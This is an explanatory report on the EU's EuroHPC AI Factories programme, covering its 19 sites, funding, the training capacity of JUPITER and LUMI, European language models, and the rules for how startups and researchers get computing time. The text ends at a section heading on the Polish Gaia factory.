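# EuroHPC AI Factories and AI Gigafactories: Europe's public AI computing

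## EuroHPC and its network of 19 AI Factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the European Union body that buys supercomputers jointly with European states. In its first years it served mainly scientists. Since 2024 it has also been setting up AI Factories, publicly funded centres where startups, small firms and researchers get computing time for artificial intelligence, along with data, training and technical help. It has selected 19 of them in 16 countries, but fewer than half can offer a EuroHPC machine so far. In July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven AI Gigafactories, much larger facilities that industry would lead, but has not yet chosen any winners.

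### How EuroHPC works

The EU created EuroHPC in 2018, and since 2020 the organisation has run its own affairs from Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 Participating States and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). A Participating State is a country that belongs to EuroHPC and helps fund its projects. Some, such as Norway, are outside the EU. The private members are industry associations.

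In the usual process, a national computing centre, often backed by a consortium of several countries, offers to host a EuroHPC supercomputer, and the board chooses among the offers. EuroHPC then runs the purchase and owns or co-owns the machine, while the host centre operates it. EuroHPC and the countries that paid divide up the machine's computing time, and each may use its share or allocate it to others.

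The early machines were mainly for science, so most of their nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer) have ordinary processors. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports that the eight systems operating in January 2026 had 15,597 such nodes and 7,869 with the kind of chip that AI needs. It also reports that 145 million node-hours of computing time had been awarded to 2,334 projects since December 2021.

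### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, does a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI models consist mostly of such calculations. Training builds a model by repeatedly running through a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Computing centres grant time in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip used for one hour. A firm that runs 100 chips for 50 hours therefore uses 5,000 GPU-hours.

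A science supercomputer with enough AI chips can train models reasonably well but is less suited to inference. Scientists submit a job, wait in a queue and collect the result later, whereas a company with a live product needs an answer as soon as a customer asks. AI developers also tend to build their software on commercial clouds and have to rework it for a science supercomputer.

Some of the new systems are meant to fix this. In *NVIDIA GB200 NVL4 by HPE (HammerHAI)*, the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS promises cloud-style software on its coming machine so that developers can easily move existing work over. ActuIA reported that the plan for Jülich, the German centre that hosts Europe's fastest supercomputer, includes a separate inference module called JARVIS.

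### The case for public AI computing

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised AI startups access to Europe's public supercomputers in September 2023. The Commission proposed the AI Factories in its "AI innovation package" in January 2024. The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU law, adopted Regulation 2024/1732 that June. The regulation added AI Factories to EuroHPC's legal tasks, which allowed it to buy machines primarily for AI and make startups one of its main user groups.

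Supporters usually cite arguments from two 2024 reports. In May, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, concluded that the EU had failed to speed up AI investment enough to keep pace with the world leaders. According to heise online's summary, *EU Court of Auditors*, the auditors estimated that the investment gap between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. In September, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi delivered a report on European competitiveness to the Commission. He argued that Europe was falling behind in developing large AI models and recommended expanding EuroHPC and adding capacity for AI training in public supercomputing centres.

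Draghi's recommendation directly supports the programme. The auditors' report supports it less than it appears to. The auditors' main complaints were that the Commission coordinated poorly with national governments, lacked a proper system for monitoring AI investment, and had raised its own research spending without attracting much more private money. The AI Factories partly address the first complaint, since the EU and national governments choose and pay for the sites together. They do little about the third, because the money announced for them is EU and national money.

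The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the amendment that authorised the gigafactories, describes even the most advanced AI Factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". The case for the 19 sites therefore rests much more on giving many smaller users access to computing power than on competing with the largest American and Chinese developers. There is at least evidence of demand for that access. In August 2026, Reuters reporter Marchandon reported in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* that EuroHPC officials say demand exceeds the available AI computing power.

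### The 19 sites

EuroHPC opened two calls for candidates in September 2024. One was for centres that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer and wanted to build an AI Factory around it. The other was for centres that wanted a new AI supercomputer or an AI upgrade to an existing one. The board chose among the candidates in three rounds (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

| Selected | AI Factory | Country | Machine |
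| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | BSC AIF | Spain (Barcelona) | MareNostrum 5, plus an AI upgrade |
| | IT4LIA | Italy | Leonardo now; new machine to come |
| | LUMI AIF | Finland | LUMI now; LUMI-AI in 2027 |
| | L-AIF | Luxembourg | MeluXina now; MeluXina-AI to come |
| | MIMER | Sweden | New machine |
| | HammerHAI | Germany (Stuttgart) | New machine |
| | Pharos | Greece | Daedalus |
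| March 2025 | JAIF | Germany (Jülich) | JUPITER |
| | AI2F | France | Alice Recoque, in 2027 |
| | AI:AT | Austria | New machine |
| | BRAIN++ | Bulgaria | Discoverer+ now; new machine to come |
| | PIAST | Poland (Poznań) | New machine |
| | SLAIF | Slovenia | Vega now; Vega-AI to come |
| October 2025 | CZAI | Czechia | New machine, KarolAIna |
| | LitAI | Lithuania | New machine |
| | NLAIF | Netherlands | New machine |
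| | Gaia | Poland (Kraków) | New machine |
| | RO AI | Romania | New machine |
| | 1HealthAI | Spain (Galicia) | New machine |

The plan includes 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade. Three sites rely on systems EuroHPC was already buying for other purposes. EuroHPC expects the plan to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

The sites' planned specialities vary widely. The Bulgarian factory plans to develop Bulgarian-language models and AI for robots, the Austrian one focuses on manufacturing, and the second Spanish one covers human, animal and environmental health. The Dutch centre plans to specialise in sensitive data such as health records.

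Countries without a factory can apply for an AI Factory Antenna, a national support centre that has no large EuroHPC machine of its own but has remote access to the one at a partner factory. EuroHPC selected 13 Antennas in October 2025. AlgeriaTech's *What the April 2026 milestones actually contain* lists seven in EU countries (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six outside the EU (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom).

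EuroHPC describes the factories and Antennas as a federated network in which users anywhere should find similar services, but this federation is at an early stage. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU was still inviting proposals for a three-year project to write common service standards for the factories and Antennas and connect their data services (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

### Which factories have a machine

EuroHPC has selected all 19 factories and many have begun offering some services, but not all of their supercomputers have been deployed. The same AlgeriaTech article describes all 19 factories as "now deployed", which is true only in the sense that they have been selected and many offer some services.

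Two factories now have the EuroHPC machine their plans depended on. JUPITER is running in Jülich and ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers. The newer machine, Daedalus, belongs to the Greek factory Pharos. EuroHPC JU and its Greek partner inaugurated it on 19 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

Another six factories, in Barcelona, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Bulgaria and Slovenia, are using older EuroHPC systems until their AI machines or upgrades arrive. They can serve users today, but they share these systems with existing scientific users. Finland's replacement, LUMI-AI, is due in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC signed the contract only in August 2026, about twenty months after it had selected the site. It was the sixth supercomputer contract under the AI Factory programme, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering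 next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

Ten factories had no EuroHPC machine to offer when EuroHPC took stock in January 2026. The Stuttgart and Swedish factories are the furthest along. HLRS in Stuttgart scheduled HammerHAI for the second half of 2026, and the Swedish supercomputing organisation NAISS expected to install its machine "later in 2026", according to its *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026). The Swedish machine is separate from Arrhenius, a general-purpose EuroHPC supercomputer that opened at the same university in September. The other eight are the Austrian, Czech, Dutch, Lithuanian and Romanian factories, both Polish ones, and the one in Galicia.

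EuroHPC's January list puts the French factory among those with "existing" systems, and its press releases in early 2026 counted Alice Recoque, along with JUPITER, among the supercomputers it had "already procured". Procured here means ordered, under a contract EuroHPC signed in November 2025. A year later, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) still gave 2027 for the machine's arrival. GENCI, the French computing agency that leads the project, expects it to be operational by the end of that year (*Alice Recoque*). Until then, the French factory gives its users time on three national supercomputers, Jean Zay, Adastra and Joliot-Curie (AIwire, 2025).

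Of the 19 factories, eight can offer a EuroHPC machine, one has national machines as a stopgap, and ten had nothing installed at the start of 2026. These ten can still train people, prepare data and help companies apply for computing time elsewhere. I expect this to be useful to firms new to AI, but of little use to firms that are short of chips.

### The money

Half or more of EuroHPC's public money comes from the states. The EU's contribution for 2021–2027 has a ceiling of €4,122.3 million, which the Council's 2026 regulation draws from three EU programmes:

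| EU programme | Up to (€ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Horizon Europe (research) | 1,660.0 |
| Digital Europe (digital technology) | 2,142.3 |
| Connecting Europe Facility (infrastructure) | 320.0 |
| Total | 4,122.3 |

The Participating States must at least match the total. The ceiling covers all of EuroHPC's activities, not only AI Factories, and includes €92 million for administration and €160 million for quantum research. The regulation also let EU countries pay their share of an AI Factory with leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund if they transferred it to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

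The EU's share of the cost varies by machine. EuroHPC pays half of the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the other half. For mid-range machines and upgrades, the EU pays 35% of the purchase price, according to EuroHPC.

Some of this spending is also industrial policy. EuroHPC is legally required to use European suppliers as far as possible, and it ordered LUMI-AI from Bull, a manufacturer that the French state bought in March 2026. Bull supplies its own network and cooling technology, but the AI chips come from the American company AMD (The Next Web, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, 2026).

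A machine also costs more than its contract price. EuroHPC JU (2025) budgeted €354.8 million to buy, install and maintain Alice Recoque. CEA, the French research organisation that will house it, puts the cost of the whole project at €554 million over five years of operation, about €200 million more.

This helps explain why published totals for the programme differ so much. The two most common, €2.6 billion and €10 billion, cover different things.

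The €2.6 billion covers only the AI Factories and Antennas and combines EU and national money. The first seven factories came to €1.5 billion, according to EUbusiness, and the next six to about €485 million, according to ActuIA. The October 2025 round added over €500 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU expands AI Factories network and launches AI Antennas* (2025). For the Antennas, AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) reports about €55 million from the EU, which the states match, for a total of about €110 million. The announced amounts add up to just under €2.6 billion.

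The €10 billion is EuroHPC's estimate of all investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027. It includes the €2.6 billion, so adding the two would count the factories twice. It also includes machines that EuroHPC bought for science before AI Factories existed.

EuroHPC's website gives a third figure, a total budget of €8.2 billion. This is almost exactly twice the EU ceiling, so it is probably the EU's maximum contribution plus the minimum matching contribution from the states. EuroHPC's presentations give the €10 billion as a rounded total, without a breakdown that would explain the difference.

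## What JUPITER and LUMI can train

When JUPITER opened in September 2025, Thomas Lippert, director of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, said that "the most complex AI models can now be trained and applied" (EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER*, 2025). The next month, Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, judged that the factory machines suit mid-sized models and cannot match the private clusters that produce the large commercial ones. Lippert's claim would be roughly true if one team had the whole machine for several months, but no team gets anything close to that, so Lemke and Schneider are right in practice.

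### The two machines

JUPITER trains AI models on its Booster, which has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip. EuroHPC owns JUPITER and paid half its cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, Germany's national supercomputing alliance, jointly allocate the computing time. The planned JARVIS module will be a cloud-based inference platform that includes experimental European technology, according to Helmholtz's *Europe's AI Booster* (2025).

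LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is older than JUPITER and has about 11,900 AMD MI250X chips, according to *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025). Its successor, LUMI-AI, will use AMD's newer MI430X chips. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity, while the LUMI consortium expects capacity for conventional scientific computing to nearly double.

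### Why the TOP500 does not measure AI capacity

LUMI was eleventh in the TOP500 in June 2026, six places below JUPITER. The ranking depends on how fast a machine solves a large system of equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. Climate and physics simulations often need that precision, but AI training mostly doesn't, so developers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process many times faster.

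JUPITER reaches 1 exaflop on the TOP500 test, meaning 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. At 8-bit precision its theoretical peak is 40 exaflops, according to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. EuroHPC advertises 80 exaflops, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Ordinary training rarely benefits from this.

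How much a machine gains from lower precision depends on its chips. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results for a separate test that mixes high and low precision. LineShine, the Chinese system that leads the main ranking, has no AI chips and ran only 3.6 times faster on the mixed test than on the main one. The American runner-up, El Capitan, ran 9.2 times faster, and the Japanese company SoftBank's CHIE-4 ran 24.4 times faster. A country that bought computers to climb the main ranking could therefore end up with a machine poorly suited to AI.

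Entering the TOP500 is also voluntary, and owners of large private AI clusters often don't enter them. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June (TOP500, 2026). Companies were building AI data centres quickly that year, so most of the new capacity was probably missing from the list.

### What European teams have trained

The size of a training run depends mainly on the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A common estimate is:

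training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEuroLLM reference models (38) | 2.15 billion each | 100 billion each | 1.3 × 10^21 each | LUMI |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | LUMI |
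| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | EuroHPC grants |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Alps (Switzerland) |

Apertus is a useful comparison from outside EuroHPC. Swiss researchers trained it on Alps, a public machine with 10,752 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. Their run was more than ten times the size of either large EuroHPC run in the table.

**TildeOpen.** Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI through the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge in June 2024 (Tilde). It used about 1.5 million of them to train TildeOpen on 768 chips, about 6% of LUMI's chips. Training would take about twelve weeks at that rate if it ran without a break.

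In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to make their 34-language model work equally well in smaller languages. They repeated text up to 2.5 times in languages that had little of it. They gave the languages roughly equal weight at the beginning and end of training, and used a mix closer to the natural proportions of the text for the two-thirds in between.

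The effort improved language quality. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for an early version of EuroLLM-22B and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. This was a small test, with two editors per language and a few thousand words from each model. TildeOpen also came first on tests of grammar and reading comprehension. Gemma 2 did clearly better on questions that require stored knowledge, scoring 69.3% to TildeOpen's 59.9% on a translated version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

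Gemma 2 was already old by then. Bergmanis and colleagues wanted to compare training methods, so they left out models trained by distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a larger one. That is a fair way to judge their method, but it excludes newer competitors, such as Gemma 3, that a customer would consider.

**EuroLLM.** The team behind EuroLLM, led from Lisbon, did test its model against newer competitors. EuroLLM-22B covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and the team trained it with three EuroHPC grants. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) includes these scores, out of 100:

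| Model | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, EU languages | Coding | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | 67.9 | 61.7 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B (France) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (US) | 80.1 | 68.2 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B (US) | 80.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-A3B (China) | 85.0 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 82.2 |

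EuroLLM-22B is about level with the best of these at translation but well behind at most other tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, it scored 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It beats Apertus on most tests with a third of the parameters. Both are fully open, meaning their developers published the training data and code as well as the model. OLMo is also fully open and is far better at coding.

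More computing time alone would not close the gap. Qwen-3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developer Alibaba reports training it on about 36 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to EuroLLM-22B's total. This somewhat understates the compute behind Qwen, because it excludes the training of the larger models Alibaba used to help train it. Still, much of Qwen's lead must come from better data and methods, including the use of those larger models.

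**OpenEuroLLM** is a consortium of European research centres and companies building a family of open models. In July 2025, it and the data project HPLT released 38 small reference models, each for a single language. Training each model took about 3,000 GPU-hours on LUMI (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The models are meant for research, such as comparing how well the same recipe works in different languages.

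The consortium has since released Prelude 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026) describes it as the consortium's first large language model and the start of a new family. OpenEuroLLM also describes a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model, which would be similar in size to TildeOpen.

The consortium's most useful product so far may be shared data. It put a catalogue of training datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum so that teams don't each have to collect and store their own copies (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). It also worked with the EuroLLM team to generate synthetic training text for languages with too little real text.

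### How large a run JUPITER could handle

None of these projects shows the limit of the hardware. A rough upper estimate for JUPITER assumes that one team has the whole machine for 90 days:

- 24,000 chips
- 10^15 FLOP per second per chip
- 40% efficiency, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other
- 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds

Multiplying these gives about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, around 200 times the compute used to train TildeOpen. At that speed, JUPITER could repeat the TildeOpen run in under eleven hours.

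The assumed chip speed is slightly high. Halving EuroHPC's 80 exaflops to remove the speedup for sparse data, and again for 16-bit numbers, gives 20 exaflops, or 8.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Training partly in 8-bit would be faster.

The assumed 40% efficiency is a bigger risk. TildeOpen's 1.5 million GPU-hours imply that it trained at about 17% of the MI250X's rated speed, and the figure for OpenEuroLLM's small models is about 31%. Teams usually get higher efficiency on Nvidia chips, which have more mature software, but a run across 24,000 chips would lose time to hardware failures. With 17% efficiency and the lower chip speed, JUPITER's total falls to about 2.6 × 10^25.

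By the same method, LUMI could perform between 0.6 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the efficiencies the two projects achieved there. LUMI-AI will overtake JUPITER if it trains models ten times as fast as LUMI, but the tenfold increase in "AI capacity" may partly reflect lower-precision arithmetic.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that the presumption is wrong. JUPITER could cross the threshold in 12 to 34 days. Training TildeOpen took about 1/28 of the threshold amount, and training EuroLLM-22B took about 1/18.

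JUPITER's total is also close to what a leading laboratory uses. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year used under 10^26 FLOP. On the optimistic assumptions, JUPITER would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

### The 2026 competition for a frontier model

In February 2026 the EU opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to use its supercomputers to train an open model much larger than TildeOpen. The model had to be equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, and the organisers wanted it to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). According to the Italian computing centre Cineca, a private company based and controlled in the EU had to lead each bid, and bidders needed experience with models of over 100 billion parameters.

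In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model for all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year. On JUPITER alone, that equals 600 chips running all year, or about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% efficiency. Time on the other machines could bring the total close to 10^25. If the 2.5% applies only to the computing time that EuroHPC controls, the prize is considerably smaller.

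This would be too little for a conventional model of 400 billion parameters. JUPITER's part of the prize would be enough to train it on only about 3 trillion tokens, fewer than EuroLLM-22B was trained on with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. The competition therefore called for modular designs such as mixture-of-experts, where each token passes through only a few parts of the model. If EUROPA's model used 40 billion parameters per token, the same computing time would be enough for about 32 trillion tokens, which is plenty.

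So the plan is feasible on paper, and would produce a much larger model than any EuroHPC machine has trained so far. Beating the state of the art would be harder, because the prize provides less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP if it comes from JUPITER alone, and EUROPA's failed attempts would also use some of that compute.

### Why JUPITER is not a frontier laboratory

The 90-day estimate assumes that everyone else stops using JUPITER, which won't happen. More than 30 projects, in fields from chemistry to climate modelling, were using it before it formally opened. LUMI has supported more than 4,600 projects since it started (LUMI, 2026). These users have a legitimate claim to the machines, which their governments helped pay for.

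Laboratories also need computing time before the final training run, because they train many smaller models to find out which data and settings work. In 2025, for example, OpenEuroLLM was awarded 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for "essential experimentation" (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), as much as TildeOpen's entire main training run took.

Turning a trained model into a product takes more computing. Tilde received 1.2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER to adapt its model for uses such as company search and assistants (Tilde). At 40% efficiency, that allocation would provide almost five times the computation used in the original training run, though Tilde may not need all of it. Running the product for its users requires further computing for inference.

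Private clusters can do all this because one company controls them. The largest are also much bigger than JUPITER. Lemke and Schneider put Colossus, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 200,000 AI chips in October 2025, more than eight times as many as JUPITER has. Even if those chips were no faster than JUPITER's, the same 90-day calculation would give 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus could match JUPITER's best case with an eighth of its chips, leaving the rest to run experiments and serve users.

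A closer comparison is the French developer Mistral, which in June 2025 announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips in its first phase. Analysts often compare different chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so Mistral's first phase would have about 45,000. If Mistral built it as planned, one European startup would have more AI computing power than Europe's fastest public supercomputer, which is also shared with other users such as climate scientists.

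### Dependence on American chips

Nearly all of this computing power, public and private, comes from chips designed by American companies. Even the CPUs in the French-built LUMI-AI come from AMD.

Kyosovska and Renda argue that suddenly losing access to advanced Nvidia chips would cripple Europe. They recommend that the EU buy from more suppliers, favour open-source chip designs, invest in computing that does not need GPUs, and secure its supply of memory chips.

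LUMI uses AMD chips, which give EuroHPC an alternative if Nvidia raises prices or runs short. But this can mean extra work for users, because developers write most AI software for Nvidia chips first. *MiniLingua* (2025), which trained a small open model for European languages, needed a version of a standard Nvidia training program adapted for LUMI. AMD is also American, so choosing it does not protect Europe from a change in US export policy.

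The best-known European alternative is SiPearl, a French designer of supercomputer processors. Its Rhea1 chip is intended for JUPITER's Cluster, a smaller module that complements the Booster. In September 2025 the plan was to install the chip in 2026–2027, according to Particle.news' *Jupiter, Europe's First Exascale‑Class Supercomputer, Inaugurated in Jülich*.

Rhea1 will not reduce JUPITER's dependence on Nvidia for AI, even if it arrives on time. It is a general-purpose processor for scientific programs that run badly on GPUs, and it is far too slow to train large models. To replace the Booster's 24,000 chips, Europe would need its own AI chip, with software good enough that developers would move their work to it.

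## How startups and researchers get computing time: the rules and the Polish case

A company that wants time on JUPITER or LUMI has to apply to EuroHPC, which has offered three routes for companies since April 2025. Access is free for startups, and EuroHPC promises short response times. It apparently doesn't publish its actual response times, so it is hard to check whether it keeps that promise.

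### Three routes for companies

The playground is for newcomers to supercomputing. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a company sends a brief application, and staff check only that the company is eligible and the project technically suitable. The fast lane is for startups and small firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets its limit at 50,000 GPU-hours. Both routes are first come, first served, and each project can use only one machine.

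Larger requests go through the large-scale route, which has two deadlines a month. Outside experts review the proposals after each deadline. The grants directory Granted reproduces EuroHPC's terms for this route in *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*.

| Route | Computing time | Duration | Promised response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Small | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
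| Fast lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after the deadline |

A full fast-lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. It would cover sixteen of OpenEuroLLM's small reference models, which took about 3,000 GPU-hours each on LUMI. The same amount of time would cost about $150,000 commercially, by Granted's estimate. A playground grant is far smaller, apparently a fixed 5,000 GPU-hours, according to slides from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations (*Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers*, 2025). That is enough to run about two chips for three months.

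The upper limit of the large-scale route is less clear. On Barcelona's MareNostrum 5, a single project can request up to 4.6 million GPU-hours, but only 339,000 are available per month. Using the largest grant would take almost 14 months, but the route allows only 12. The practical limit is therefore about 4.1 million GPU-hours, or about 460 GPUs running all year.

AI startups and other small AI firms pay nothing if they use the computing time for innovation, while larger companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. In return, users must acknowledge EuroHPC in publications, help publicise their results and write a final report. Applicants do not have to be in the EU. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU also accepts companies from countries such as Britain, Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye.

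All these companies compete for a limited part of each machine. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps the three routes together at 30% of EuroHPC's share of the computing time. Where EuroHPC holds half the time, companies can get at most 15% of the machine this way. On JUPITER, that would be equivalent to about 3,600 chips.

### Scientists and support services

Researchers who use AI have a separate route, capped at 25% of EuroHPC's share. It offers six-month grants, and EuroHPC JU (2025) promises access within a month of each deadline. IT4Innovations puts the grants at 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, or roughly 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours on nodes with four GPUs. Decisions on conventional science projects take much longer, up to four months for regular projects and six for the very largest, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

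The European Commission also launched a pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. It is meant to bring together computing, data, funding and expertise for scientists who use AI, and it supplements EuroHPC's routes to computing time.

Companies that don't know where to start can ask one of more than 30 national EuroCC competence centres, which advise on supercomputing and direct firms to a suitable factory. Once a project has computing time, engineers from EPICURE, a EuroHPC support project, will help make its code run efficiently at no charge. FFplus offers money to small firms, with over €24 million across six calls. One of its calls in 2025 drew 350 submissions. FFplus has no computing time of its own to give (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*), so firms that win a grant are expected to obtain time separately, through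 EuroHPC or a national scheme.

Some factories offer startups more than computing time. The Barcelona factory's startup accelerator, which moved from a pilot to full operation in October 2026, also provides mentoring and training. Startups can get some of the accelerator's services through Nvidia's startup programme (Rojas, 2026, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*).

### Is the process too bureaucratic?

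In *EU AI factories require proposal calls and endless ethical questionnaires*, the entrepreneur Pieter Levels (2025) described trying to get a GPU. He clicked a button marked "Access now", expecting to rent one as he would from a cloud company. After registering, he had to choose from a list of calls for proposals, fit his business to one of them and answer pages of ethics questions, including one on "respect for human agency". He applied anyway and had not heard back when he wrote the post.

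A month later, EuroHPC JU (2025) announced that applying had become faster and simpler, citing the playground and fast lane routes. But those had already been open for six months when Levels applied, so he was probably complaining about the simplified process.

Levels also suggested that the EU instead subsidise chip rental from European cloud companies such as Hetzner and OVHcloud. The EU would still have to check who qualifies, but it wouldn't have to review every project. His criticism is strongest for the smallest grants, because a long ethics form is hard to justify for 5,000 GPU-hours, worth about $15,000 at Granted's prices.

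One founder's experience may not be typical, and public figures that would show whether it is are hard to find. EuroHPC's total of 2,334 projects covers every use of its machines since 2021. EuroHPC JU's *Update EuroHPC MASP* lists separate figures for an earlier AI route, which awarded 2.2 million node-hours to 54 projects between April and October 2024. That is about 41,000 per project, compared with about 840,000 on the route for the largest scientific computations. The document does not give the number of applicants EuroHPC turned down, how long the successful ones waited or how many were startups.

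The shortage of chips may be a bigger problem than the paperwork. In 2026 EuroHPC's large-scale call listed MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI as unavailable for new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand", according to Granted's copy of the notice. CSC, which operates LUMI, also reports consistently high demand for its GPUs. A company gains little from a decision within ten working days if the machine it needs is full. EuroHPC advises applicants to choose a different machine, but a team that has prepared its software for LUMI's AMD chips may have to adapt it for Nvidia's.

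### What Polish companies want

*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups*, a 2026 study by Króliński and Lemke for the think tank interface, examines demand in Poland, which has two AI Factories: PIAST in Poznań and Gaia in Kraków. They chose Poland because it is not an obvious place for advanced AI. The EU's innovation scoreboard puts it in the lowest group, "emerging innovators", so new activity there would be better evidence that public computing makes a difference.

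Ten organisations gave interviews of about 45 minutes each. One was Cyfronet, the computing centre behind Gaia, and four were industry associations and research bodies. The other five were startups: three in health and life sciences, one in space and one in defence. None of the startups was building a large general-purpose model.

| Need or concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 10) |
| --- | --- |
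| Storing and processing data in Europe | 10 |
| Cost of computing | 7 |
| Protection of intellectual property | 6 |
| Lack of usable data | 6 |
| Bureaucracy and delay | 5 |
| A managed service instead of a bare machine | 5 |
| Local human support | 5 |
| Easy switching to and from commercial clouds | 4 |
| Isolation from other users that an outside auditor could verify | 3 |

All five startups mentioned cost. One wanted a decision within two to four weeks, and EuroHPC's promised times would meet that. Even a large-scale applicant who had just missed a deadline would wait about two weeks for the next one and two more for a decision.

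The high count for European data storage is a little misleading, because interviewees usually mentioned it as a need of certain regulated sectors, and not every company needed it for its own product. Króliński and Lemke think most of the startups would accept an American cloud provider that guaranteed European storage, left them full ownership of their work, made no commercial use of their data and allowed independent audits. One startup had avoided the question by buying its own machines, mainly to save money but also because it attributes up to 95% of its value to data it has collected and labelled.

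Four of the five startups wanted public computing mainly for training. One of them argued that commercial clouds should handle inference because they already have data centres around the world. Another startup pointed out that inference is the largest cost, because training lasts a month or two while a finished product may run around the clock for years. Free training time would not help much with the cost of inference.

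### What Gaia offers, and what stands in the way

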